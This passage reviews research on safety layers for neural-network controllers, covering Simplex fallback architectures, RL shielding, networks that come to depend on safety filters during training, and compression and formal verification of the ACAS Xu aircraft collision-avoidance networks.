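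On the pendulum, the researchers started with a deliberately undertrained network. It proposed an unrecoverable action in 976 of 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. Retraining corrected it quickly. Of 2,000 runs with the rules layer on, only 28 involved a takeover, and only one of those was in the last 1,000 runs.

The insulin pump is a harder case for a fallback controller, because the fallback can only switch the pump off and can't remove insulin already delivered. Phan and colleagues simulated a person with type 1 diabetes using three equations that model insulin moving from under the skin into the blood, where it lowers glucose. This takes time, so the glucose reading can still be normal after the pump has delivered too much insulin.

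The rules layer accounts for the delay by simulating the patient with the pump off until glucose stops falling. If the lowest point is below 4 mmol/L, the bottom of the safe range, the state is unrecoverable.

This network, too, was deliberately poor, to represent a controller whose training did not match its patient. The rules layer took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In tests without the rules layer, 1,000 of 1,000 runs reached an unrecoverable state before retraining, and none did afterward. The average reward rose by a factor of 2.9, mostly because runs lasted the full 500 steps instead of 217.

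The paper leaves some doubt about what produced this improvement. It reports 61 network updates, although its method calls for at least one per takeover and takeovers occurred in 250 runs. The published reward formula for the pump also has no separate penalty for a rejected dose, only deductions that grow as glucose moves away from its target.

The simulated patient was also easy to control. Its equations included no randomness or meals, and the rules layer used the same equations to make its predictions. The layer checked only for low glucose, so a network that gave no insulin would never have triggered a takeover, and only the reward discouraged high glucose.

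### A version that trains on the fallback's actions

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied the same architecture to a microgrid, a small power network with its own solar panels, diesel generator and battery. Two of the four authors had also worked on the 2019 design. In a detailed power-system simulator, a neural network regulated the solar panels' voltage, which had to stay within 3 percent of 480 volts. The fallback was a droop controller, a standard device that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to the power flowing.

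Simulating every proposed command would be slow on a system that needs a new one every 3.2 milliseconds. The designers therefore built the rules layer around a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state and zero or higher everywhere else. It must also satisfy

dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0

while the fallback controller is in charge, where σ is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it cannot drop below zero. Every state with h above zero is therefore recoverable.

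For each command the network proposes, the rules layer estimates h one time step ahead from its current value and rates of change, then subtracts the largest possible error in the estimate. It hands control to the fallback if the result is zero or less, or if the state might leave the range in which that error bound holds. The calculation only requires evaluating a polynomial, and it isn't overly cautious. When Damare and colleagues substituted a controller that kept raising the voltage, the rules layer stepped in about three time steps before the voltage would have exceeded its limit.

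Damare and colleagues compared retraining the controller by the 2019 background method with retraining it on records of the fallback controller's actions and what the system did next. They report comparable benefits but give no separate figures. They prefer the second method because the sensors supply the next state, so no simulation is needed. This saves computing time, but the designers still need a model of the microgrid to construct the barrier certificate.

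The training data differed from those in the pendulum experiment, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. When the network proposes an unrecoverable command, Damare and colleagues still add that command to the data, with a reward of −1,000. Only the samples from the rest of the takeover contain the fallback's actions. Retraining also begins with the samples from the network's original training, which penalised unrecoverable commands in the same way. The network therefore has plenty of examples of commands to avoid, which the pendulum networks lacked.

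The findings are compatible if training on the fallback's actions is harmless when the network's penalised proposals are also included, and fails only when the fallback's actions replace those proposals. Retraining the same network on the fallback's actions, with and without the penalised proposals, would confirm this, but neither paper did so.

The microgrid experiment also tested retraining only lightly. The network was already good and never triggered a takeover in 100 ordinary runs of each of three grid layouts. To provoke takeovers, the researchers searched 100,000 starting states per layout for ones in which a small, deliberately chosen change to the network's inputs would produce an unrecoverable command. They found 8, 6 and 5 such states. They then retrained the network on these cases one after another, with the fallback in control for between 40 and 128 steps in total. The original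 training had used a million samples. With so few new ones, the choice between the fallback's actions and the network's proposals may have made little difference.

Retraining worked better after longer takeovers. When the fallback handed back control soonest, the retrained networks still failed in some cases. They passed every case under either of two stricter hand-back conditions, which gave the network more steps to learn from. Damare and colleagues tested for this weakness only on the states used in retraining, so the result does not show whether the networks would resist new attacks.

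The fallback's actions also have to be worth copying. The droop controller takes about 102 milliseconds to bring the voltage to its target on the simplest layout, compared with 68 for the original network, but its actions serve the same purpose as the network's. In contrast, the rover's random turns and the pump's shutdown serve only safety.

### A physics-based teacher on a walking robot

All of these experiments took place in simulation. Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, retrained the network on a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. Sha is one of the designers of the original Simplex architecture. *Real-DRL* has a network called the student, a fallback controller called the teacher, and a trigger that switches between them.

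The trigger checks the robot's state, not the action the student proposes. Indoors, the safety limits allowed the robot's forward speed to differ from the commanded speed by up to 0.6 m/s, and its body height from the commanded height by up to 0.12 m. The teacher takes over when the robot reaches the edge of a smaller range, set as a fixed fraction of these limits, and the student resumes once the robot is back inside that range. The gap between the smaller range and the safety limits gives the teacher time to act despite computing and motor delays.

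The teacher computes motor commands from a physics-based model of the robot's body. At each takeover it updates the model from the latest sensor reading, picks a target state closer to the centre of the safe range, and solves a set of matrix inequalities to find commands that lead there. This took 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer, 36 on a computer made for robots and 150 on a Raspberry Pi. The robot needs a new command every 33 milliseconds, so the two slower machines would use up some of the safety margin.

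The student learns from two stores of experience. One holds its own actions from inside the smaller range, and the other holds the teacher's actions from takeovers. Ordinary random sampling would seldom pick the teacher's examples, because takeovers become rare as the student improves. Mao and colleagues therefore made their share of each training batch depend on how close the robot is to danger. In a batch of N samples,

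number from the teacher = N × (ρ₁V + ρ₂), rounded up and never more than N,

where V measures the robot's distance from the centre of the safe range. It is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the safety limits. The constants ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the designer's choice. With N = 5, ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0, a state with V = 0.5 calls for three samples from the teacher and two from the student.

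The rule's effect varied widely with the constants used in the experiments. For a simulated robot on rough ground, ρ₁ was 0.01 and ρ₂ was 0.05, so the teacher supplied 26 of 512 samples at the centre and only 31 at the edge. For a simulated pole on a cart, ρ₁ was 10 and ρ₂ was 0.1, so the teacher supplied 52 samples at the centre and all 512 once V reached 0.09, less than a third of the way to the edge.

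Real-DRL does not record penalised proposals. In the published procedure, the student's last action before a takeover enters neither store. This resembles the method that failed on the pendulum, yet one of Real-DRL's successful tests used the same kind of machine. The reward may explain the difference. In the cart test, the student gains points at each step for moving the machine towards the centre of the safe range and loses points for moving it away, so its own actions include many low-scoring examples. These low scores may serve the same purpose as the penalty used by Phan and colleagues, though again no experiment isolates this effect.

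### Tests on the robot and in simulation

The physical robot began with a network trained in a simulator to walk at 0.6 m/s, and its new task was to walk at 0.35 m/s. Mao and colleagues compared their system, Real-DRL, with Phy-DRL, which builds physics into the network's training. The Phy-DRL network had trained with varied friction and delays in the simulator to prepare it for reality. On the real robot it still left the safety limits, even when it continued to learn there, while Real-DRL stayed within them. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds, or five minutes of walking, the researchers switched off the teacher and the student walked safely alone.

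They also disturbed the robot in ways that were not part of the student's training. They kicked it, pushed it from the side, dropped loads of about 4 pounds on its back, added random errors to the student's commands and interrupted the control software. The robot stayed within its limits under three combinations of these disturbances. The evidence is videos and plots of single runs, so there is no failure rate to compare with the rover's.

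In the rough-ground simulation, a Unitree Go2 robot had to walk past four waypoints over uneven terrain with obstacles and patches of ice. The student learned from scratch over 4,500 episodes.

| System | Waypoints reached | Outcome | Travel time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phy-DRL | 1 | collision | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | 2 | collision | – | – |
| Teacher alone | 4 | success | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
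| Real-DRL | 4 | success | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

Real-DRL was 18 percent faster than its teacher and used 19 percent less energy, so the student did more than imitate the teacher. Most of the safety seems to come from the teacher, which also completed the course without a network.

The neural Simplex result is weak evidence about retraining after takeovers. Mao and colleagues don't state whether the version they used for comparison retrained its network. They describe the network in that design as a black box, although Phan and colleagues did retrain theirs. The fallback controller in the comparison version also relied on a fixed model of the robot. When Mao and colleagues gave their own teacher a fixed model in a separate test, it too failed to keep the robot safe on rough ground. The fallback's model may therefore account for much of the difference in results.

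The researchers used the pole on a cart to test the parts of the system separately. Removing the teacher's examples made learning slower and less stable and lowered the reward. To test the sampling rule, they made 10 percent of the training conditions unusual and tested the student only in those conditions. It stayed within the safety limits more reliably than a student that sampled at random from a single store. With the full system, the teacher rarely had to act after 50 episodes, or about 17 minutes of simulated time.

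### What the teacher's guarantee assumes

Mao and colleagues prove that after a takeover the teacher keeps the machine within its safety limits and eventually returns it to the smaller range. The proof assumes that the error in the teacher's model stays below a fixed bound, but ice or a hard shove could push the error above it. The teacher therefore estimates the error from the previous time step and, if it is too large, adds a correction to its commands. The paper does not prove that this restores the guarantee. The correction is one step late, and on the walking robot six motor commands cannot cancel every possible error in ten measured quantities.

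The guarantee also covers only the quantities in the safety limits. The indoor limits covered forward speed and body height, so a robot that rolled sideways at an allowed speed and height would not have violated them. On rough ground the limits also covered the body's pitch and heading, but the robot relied on a separate navigation system to steer around obstacles.

The proof places conditions on the settings as well, and some of the published values do not meet them. Let 0 be the centre of the safe range and 1 the safety limit. The teacher takes over at η, aims for a point at χη, and its guarantee holds within a distance θ of that point. The zone has to include the takeover point and stay inside the safety limit, so

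η < χη + θ < 1.

The settings for the pole on a cart pass narrowly, with 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.71 against a takeover point of 0.7. For the physical robot, the paper's appendix lists η = 0.6, χ = 0.3 and θ = 0.3. The zone then ends at 0.48, so the robot is outside it when the teacher takes over. Elsewhere the appendix gives η as 0.3, which meets this condition but breaks another one, on how much model error the teacher can tolerate. The settings for rough ground also fail, with a zone that ends at 0.39 and a takeover point of 0.6. Unless these values are misprints, the proof does not cover either of the walking robots, and the test runs are the only evidence that they are safe.

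## Networks that come to depend on the rules layer during training

A rules layer that acts throughout training prevents crashes, but it also hides their consequences from the network. The network may then come to depend on the rules layer and behave safely only while the layer corrects it. This becomes dangerous if the rules layer fails or an engineer removes it. The small Surrey network still drove without crashing when the braking rules were turned off, but other researchers have run similar tests and found some networks that crashed in nearly every run.

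### How a shield works

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) gave a general method for building a rules layer, which they call a shield, and using it during training. An engineer supplies a simplified model of the environment and a safety requirement written in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements such as "the tank never overflows".

In their example, a water tank holds 100 litres and loses up to 1 litre per second. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

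A program treats this as a game between the controller and the environment. At each turn the environment can do anything the model allows, and the controller responds. The controller loses if it ever violates the requirement. The program finds every state from which the controller can avoid losing whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that lead to another such state. These states resemble the recoverable states of Simplex, but they do not depend on a particular fallback controller.

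Once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds and can let in 6 litres in that time, so the shield blocks opening when the level is above 93 litres. After the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again, so when the tank runs low the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. The full game has 602 states, and the program built the shield in under a second.

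A shield can give the network a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe choice after the network makes it. Replacement also works with a network that is already trained. Newer tools automate much of the work. For example, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the shield's model from a simulated grid world, so the user does not have to write or inspect it.

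### Which action to store

When the shield replaces an action, the designers must decide what to record. Suppose a car is close behind another, the network proposes full throttle and the rules layer applies none. The car stays safe and the step earns 1 point. (The example is invented.)

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored | What the network can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | full throttle | 1 | full throttle works here |
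| Proposed action with penalty | full throttle | 1 minus the penalty | full throttle is costly here |
| Executed action | no throttle | 1 | no throttle works here |

Krasowski and colleagues call it naive to record a proposal without a penalty, but Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield will always replace the proposal. They also point out that a penalty does not guarantee a safe network, and they require the shield to stay on after training with or without one.

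In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues analyse a related problem that they call action aliasing. If the highest safe throttle is 0.2, a filter that makes the smallest correction needed changes proposals of 0.3 and 1.0 to 0.2. Both proposals earn the same reward, so training on the reward does not favour 0.3, even though it was nearly right. A penalty proportional to the correction penalises 1.0 more heavily, because the corrections are 0.1 and 0.8. In earlier experiments that Markgraf and colleagues review, such penalties often worked better than constant penalties or none.

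Penalties can also make a network too cautious. In one of the grid worlds that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, only an unpenalised network found the best route. That network also ranked three actions at each step, and the shield carried out the highest-ranked safe one.

Storing the executed action avoids crediting the wrong action, but it leaves out the action that the rules layer rejected. This omission probably explains why networks trained this way failed in the pendulum comparison by Phan and colleagues.

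### A study of 880 networks

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues compared these choices in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). Run time assurance is an aerospace term for a rules layer. The researchers trained 880 networks in 88 configurations, with ten random seeds for each, and tested every network 100 times with the rules on and 100 times with them off.

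One task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. In the other two, a 12 kg spacecraft had to dock with another from 100 to 150 m away, in two or three dimensions. Docking meant coming within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s. The rules enforced a speed limit that fell with the distance d in metres:

speed limit = 0.2 + 0.00205d m/s,

or about 0.41 m/s at 100 m. The researchers tried four rules layers, which either switched to a fallback controller or made the smallest correction. Each type used either a boundary calculated in advance or one found by simulating the fallback. The learning algorithms were PPO, which trains on the current network's own actions, and SAC, which can also reuse older data.

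The table gives docking success in two dimensions with PPO and a rules layer that simulates the fallback and switches to it.

| Training | Success with rules on | Success with rules off |
|---|---|---|
| No rules, no penalty | 73% | 27% |
| No rules, penalty for speeding | 91% | 93% |
| Rules, proposed action stored | 92% | 34% |
| Rules, proposed action stored with penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Rules, executed action stored | 2% | 0% |

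Hamilton and colleagues conclude that networks "sometimes" become dependent, more often with PPO than with SAC, and that a penalty makes this less likely. They give no overall rate, but their full results allow a rough count for PPO. Of the eight combinations of docking task and rules layer, one is uninformative because the rules layer intervened at every step and almost no network could dock with it on. In the other seven, switching the rules off cut success by more than 10 percentage points in four cases when networks were trained without a penalty and in three when they were trained with one. The largest fall was from 96 to 19 percent. On the pendulum, PPO networks trained on their proposed actions did equally well with the rules off. The SAC networks seldom docked in any configuration, so their docking results are weak evidence about dependence.

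These falls alone do not prove dependence. The networks in the table's top row never trained with the rules, yet their success also fell, from 73 to 27 percent, when the rules were turned off, because a rules layer can compensate for any poor controller. A fairer test turns the rules off for all networks and compares those trained with the rules to those trained without them. Among the penalised networks in the table, training with the rules seems to have lowered success, to 46 percent from the 93 percent achieved without them. It seems to have raised success, from 68 to 89 percent, when the network trained with a switching rules layer whose boundary was calculated in advance.

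Chance could explain part of either difference. The study includes four groups of PPO networks trained for two-dimensional docking without rules or penalties, apparently in the same way. Their success rates with the rules off ranged from 20 to 47 percent.

The size of the penalty may also matter. Each intervention deducted 0.001 points, while each step over the speed limit deducted at least 0.1. The penalised networks in the table still triggered an average of 108 interventions per run, so they lost only about 0.11 points when a successful run earned about 2. Networks trained without the rules received the larger penalty whenever they sped, which gave them a much stronger incentive to slow down. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size to future work.

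A network can also depend on the rules layer even if its success rate barely changes without it. For the switching rules layer whose boundary was calculated in advance, unpenalised networks docked in 85 percent of runs with the rules on and 83 percent with them off. But without the rules they broke the speed limit in an average of 155 out of 230 steps, compared with about 1 out of 703 for penalised networks.

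Storing executed actions worked badly with PPO. Networks trained this way almost never docked, and on the pendulum their runs lasted an average of 65 of 200 steps with the rules off. PPO is one of the algorithms that need every recorded action to come from the current network.

Hamilton and colleagues found that penalising violations without using a rules layer trained the best networks overall. When training itself has to be safe, they recommend using the rules layer with a penalty.

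### Better training, worse driving without the filter

In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) found a benefit and a drawback in one experiment. Their simulated car drove along a curved road with stationary pedestrians on it, and a filter corrected the steering when the car was about to come too close to one. The filter is a neural network, but its designers calculate its weights from the car's equations of motion, so it needs no training data.

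The network trained with the filter collected 28 percent more reward during training than one trained without it. It hit only three pedestrians throughout training, which lasted 6,000 episodes according to one part of the paper and 60,000 according to another. Ferlez and colleagues then tested both networks for 200 episodes in each condition.

| Training | Filter during test | Episodes with a pedestrian hit | Average share of track completed |
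|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | off | 8.5% | 95% |
| Without filter | on | 0% | 100% |
| With filter | off | 44% | 62% |
| With filter | on | 0% | 100% |

With the filter off, the network trained with it hit pedestrians five times as often as the network trained without it. When the researchers moved the pedestrians from their usual positions, the gap narrowed to 60 percent for the network trained with the filter and 34 percent for the other. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian was 100 points, but the filter prevented almost every collision during training, so the network trained with it rarely received that penalty. The paper reports only one network for each kind of training, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

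Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, report a more extreme case. They trained simulated robots to cross a shared space with obstacles, using SAC and a filter that made the smallest safe correction. In the hardest setting, with three robots and four obstacles, the robots collided in 98.3 percent of episodes without the filter.

Gadipudi and colleagues identify two causes. SAC overvalues unsafe proposals because the filter corrects their consequences. The filter also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of how to escape from one.

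They addressed the overvaluation with implicit Q-learning, which estimates values only for executed actions and trains the network to copy the better ones. This cut collisions to 8 percent. Storing executed actions can therefore work well with an algorithm designed for such data, despite the failures with PPO and on the pendulum.

To fill the gap in the data, the researchers generated artificial near-collisions and used the filter to compute a safe action for each. The network learned to copy these corrective labels without any robot having to enter a dangerous position. With both changes, robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 unfiltered episodes across six settings. When the researchers put 16 robots in the space instead of three, robots whose networks were trained with the extra labels collided in 7 percent of episodes, while those whose networks were trained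 without them collided in every episode.

Gadipudi and colleagues also tested CBF-RL, a 2025 method that penalises interventions and rewards actions that satisfy the filter's constraints. It was less effective. In the hardest setting, it reduced SAC's collisions from 98.3 to 44 percent, but the share of robots that reached their goals fell from 100 to 11 percent.

### Keeping the filter on

Many designers never intend to remove the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a network can eventually perform as well inside a filter as one trained with the safety limits in mind. The proof requires the filter to prevent every violation and interfere no more than necessary, and the filter stays on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and operation so that the network learns to avoid unnecessary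 interventions.

Training without the filter and adding it later can also cause problems. In *FAITH* (2026), a network that had not trained through its filter earned less reward because it had not adapted to the corrections. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed both the rules layer and its penalty, and control worsened on a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a quadrotor. The experiment does not show which removal mattered more, because both were made at once.

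A network that depends on the filter is acceptable only if the filter is very reliable. Suppose the *ShieldNN* filter were not working in one run in 1,000 and prevented every collision in the other runs. The network trained with the filter would hit pedestrians in about 44 runs per 100,000, compared with about 8.5 for the network trained without it.

### Dependence and inherited blind spots

A network that depends on the rules layer fails on hazards that the layer can handle. This differs from an inherited blind spot, where the network learned from data produced by the same rules and so fails on the hazards they miss.

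| | Dependence | Inherited blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | drives at walls and relies on the rules layer to brake | stops for walls but hits a thin pole between two sensor beams |
| Test that reveals it | switch the rules off near a wall | add thin poles, with the rules on or off |
| Remedy | penalties, or corrective labels for near-collisions | better sensors or rules, or training data from another source |

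Training a network not to depend on the filter may even reinforce the filter's blind spots. The method of Gadipudi and colleagues trains the network to agree with the filter in dangerous situations, and their safety proof measures how far the network violates the filter's own constraints. If those constraints omit a hazard, the corrective labels and the proof omit it too.

A shield can also stop correcting a network during training if the environment does something the shield's model rules out. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use to build a shield, the controller automatically wins when this happens. If the water tank sprang a leak and drained faster than the model allows, the game would count as won and the shield would permit every action.

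Rules can push a network towards a hazard they do not cover. The *ShieldNN* filter checks for pedestrians but not for the edge of the road. After training, the network trained with the filter hit the kerb in 30 percent of episodes, compared with 8 percent for the one trained without it. Training penalised hitting the kerb by 100 points, but steering away from pedestrians often took the car to the roadside.

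Dependence also makes an existing blind spot more dangerous. If a rover's sensors pick up a pole late, a rover that has learned to slow down near obstacles may still brake for it, but one that relies on the rules layer to brake would hit it at full speed.

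## Aircraft collision avoidance with networks trained on a lookup table

In most of the experiments so far, the rules layer corrected a network that had learned much of its behaviour from other data. The networks in ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, instead learned everything from one deterministic source, a huge table of scores. In some later designs, the same table also overrides the network wherever the two disagree.

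Nobody wrote this table as a set of rules. A program computed it by optimisation.

### How the table works

Once a second, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories to its own aircraft, the ownship. The first is "clear of conflict", which requires no turn. The others are weak and strong turns to the left or right, at 1.5 and 3 degrees per second. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list seven inputs:

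- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder;
- the direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading;
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's;
- the ownship's speed;
- the intruder's speed;
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation;
- the previous advisory.

To produce the table, engineers supply a model of how the aircraft are likely to move, with penalties for collisions and for disruptive alerts. A method called dynamic programming then computes a score Q for each advisory a in each state s:

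Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′).

Here R is the immediate reward or penalty, P is the probability that state s′ follows, and the last term is the score of the best advisory available in s′. Each score therefore accounts for likely consequences many seconds ahead. The system issues the advisory with the highest score.

This table holds 600 million scores covering 120 million combinations of inputs, so engineers cannot check it by reading it, as they could a braking rule. They have to base their confidence in it on the model used to generate it and on simulation and flight tests.

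The table takes up over 2 GB at four bytes per score, even after its designers shrank the original by a factor of 180. Julian and colleagues estimated that older certified aircraft computers would need a version smaller than 120 MB.

### Compressing the table into networks

In 2016, Kyle Julian, then at Stanford University, and his colleagues proposed replacing the table with neural networks. The 2018 paper describes a network with about 600,000 parameters that computes five scores from the seven inputs. The network occupies 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

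Ordinary training would minimise the squared error of each score, but a small error can change the advisory when two scores are close. Suppose the table gives weak left −10.0 and strong left −10.4. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Weak left | Strong left | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | −10.0 | −10.4 | weak left |
| Network A | −10.3 | −10.1 | strong left |
| Network B | −9.7 | −10.7 | weak left |

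Both networks are wrong by 0.3 on each score, so they have the same squared error, but only network B preserves the advisory. Julian and colleagues therefore increased the penalty for scoring the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. They increased it four times as much for the best advisory, because each state has one best advisory and four others. The network trained with this loss function reproduced 90 to 94 percent of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72 to 74 percent for the one trained with squared error.

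The network gave a different advisory from the table in 2.02 percent of the table's states, or about 2.4 million. It still had fewer near mid-air collisions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, at 12.7 per 100,000 encounters compared with the table's 15.5. Julian and colleagues attribute this to interpolation. The network's scores change smoothly between grid points, while the table's scores jump because it uses the nearest stored state.

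The network took 50 times as long as the table to compute an advisory. Julian and colleagues replaced the network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation, and ran only the one that applied. This was slightly faster than the table but initially less safe. They then made two corrections and tested each version against an updated table in 10 million encounters.

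| System | Near collisions per 100,000 encounters | Probability of reversing a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 14.7 | 2.70% |
| 45 networks, first version | 18.5 | 4.75% |
| After the first correction | 15.6 | 4.35% |
| After both corrections | 14.5 | 3.14% |

The first correction concerned a penalty that stops the system from ending an alert too early. During an alert, if the aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other, the table lowers the score for "clear of conflict", by 15 points or more when the intruder is far away. The score drops abruptly where the penalty starts to apply, and the networks smoothed out the drop. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and applied it by formula to the networks' output instead.

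The second involved adjustments that designers make to the scores during operation, for example to prolong strong turns. These had little effect on the networks because the loss function had widened the gap between the best advisory's score and the others. Julian and colleagues retrained the networks with a loss function that identified the best advisory after the adjustments.

If every encounter counted equally, the final networks would have had about 21 fewer near collisions than the table in 10 million encounters. That difference is too small to show that the networks are safer.

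### Checking single advisories

A network can perform well on average and still give dangerous advisories for a small set of inputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed Reluplex, a program that can prove that a property holds for every input in a region. They applied it to an early set of 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers.

Each neuron in these networks passes on a positive value unchanged and turns a negative value into zero. With two linear cases per neuron, 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, using the simplex method for linear inequalities (unrelated to the Simplex architecture). It temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent, tries to repair them, and splits the problem into the neuron's two cases only after several repairs. If the search proves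 that no violating input exists, the property holds throughout the region.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant, much slower intruder | score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 |
| 2 | similar to property 1 | "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | violated in 35 networks, proved for 1 |
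| 3 and 4 | intruder directly ahead | never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks |
| 5 | intruder close and approaching from the left | strong right | proved for the one network tested |
| 7 | large vertical separation | never a strong turn | unfinished for the one network tested |
| 8 | large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "clear of conflict" or weak left | violated in the one network tested |

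They also proved properties 6, 9 and 10, each for a single network.

The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already suggested a discrepancy there, and Katz and colleagues reported that retraining would address it. Reluplex also found violations of property 2, and the researchers had to decide whether these were dangerous. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away, which the researchers judged acceptable.

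Proving property 1 alone took about 110 hours of computing time across the 41 networks. The ten properties are now a standard test for verification programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of property and network.

Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so a rounding error could in principle invalidate a result, as could a programming error. Some newer verifiers produce a proof that a separate program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens such proofs and uses the ACAS Xu networks as one of its tests. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on the probability that a network violates a property. It tests property 2, but describes it as forbidding "clear of conflict" as the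 *best* advisory, when the original requirement forbids it as the *worst*.

### Collisions over whole encounters

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory. In flight, every turn changes the geometry of the encounter and therefore the network's next input, so a series of individually reasonable advisories can still end in a collision.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an ownship that followed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They counted a near collision when the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

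Their method works backwards from near collisions:

1. Take a small group of near-collision states and an advisory that could have led to them.
2. Reverse one second of flight to find the preceding states.
3. Keep the preceding states in which the network would have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range.

If the search reaches beyond the system's range, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision. To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the network. They then replayed any dangerous encounter on the original networks without rounding the inputs.

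The search usually found a near collision in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the replays too. In one encounter, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear.

Flying slowly does not by itself make such a collision unavoidable. An intruder at the fastest speed considered, 1,200 feet per second, needs at least 46 seconds to close a gap of 60,760 feet, even if an ownship at the slowest speed, 100 feet per second, is flying towards it. In that time the ownship travels about 4,600 feet, more than enough to leave a 500-foot zone if it turns the right way.

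Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and for one fixed pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. They could not prove it safe over its full range of speeds. They found another near collision in the original networks, with the ownship flying at 964 feet per second. Random testing would probably have missed it, because in 150 million simulated encounters with a changing vertical separation, the fastest ownship in any near collision was flying at 343 feet per second.

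Bak and Tran report these encounters only for the networks, so the results do not show whether the failure came from the table or from its compression. If the table would have given the same advisories, the failure was already in the table; otherwise, training introduced it.

One encounter does suggest that the compression was at fault. A few seconds before the near collision, the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network's input jumped from one end of its range to the other, and the network's advisory switched from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) suspect that the same jump caused many of the errors in their own horizontal networks. They suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which do not jump.

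### Keeping the table for the network's mistakes

If an aircraft computer can hold a small part of the table, it can use that part wherever the network is wrong. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, built a hybrid on this principle. They divided the possible inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points in the table, and checked each box for the condition

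advisories the network can give ⊆ advisories the table gives.

If the table gives weak left at every corner, the network must give weak left throughout the box. If the corners include both weak left and strong left, either is acceptable. A program called DeepPoly settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes. Reluplex and another exact verifier, Planet, took 48 to 63 hours on the rest.

The hybrid stores the table's entries for every box where the check fails. In flight, a small module looks for the current state among the stored boxes. It uses the table if it finds the state there and the network otherwise. The module only applies a list of disagreements between the table and the network that engineers compiled before the flight, and doesn't evaluate whether an advisory is safe.

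Christensen and colleagues report that the two selected networks agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 percent of cases, and that the stored parts of the table took only 162 and 39 kB. But Damour and colleagues checked only a slice of the inputs, with both aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. This slice has 304,000 boxes, while the full range has about 37 billion. Damour and colleagues argue that decisions are usually similar at lower speeds, but most of the near collisions that Bak and Tran found by random simulation involved a much slower ownship and a much faster intruder, so a full system would need checks at those speeds too.

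Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built open-source hybrids for two simplified systems, HCAS, which gives horizontal advisories at fixed speeds, and VCAS, which gives climb and descent advisories. They ran the networks at every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong, rather than proving agreement over boxes.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
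| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks were right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

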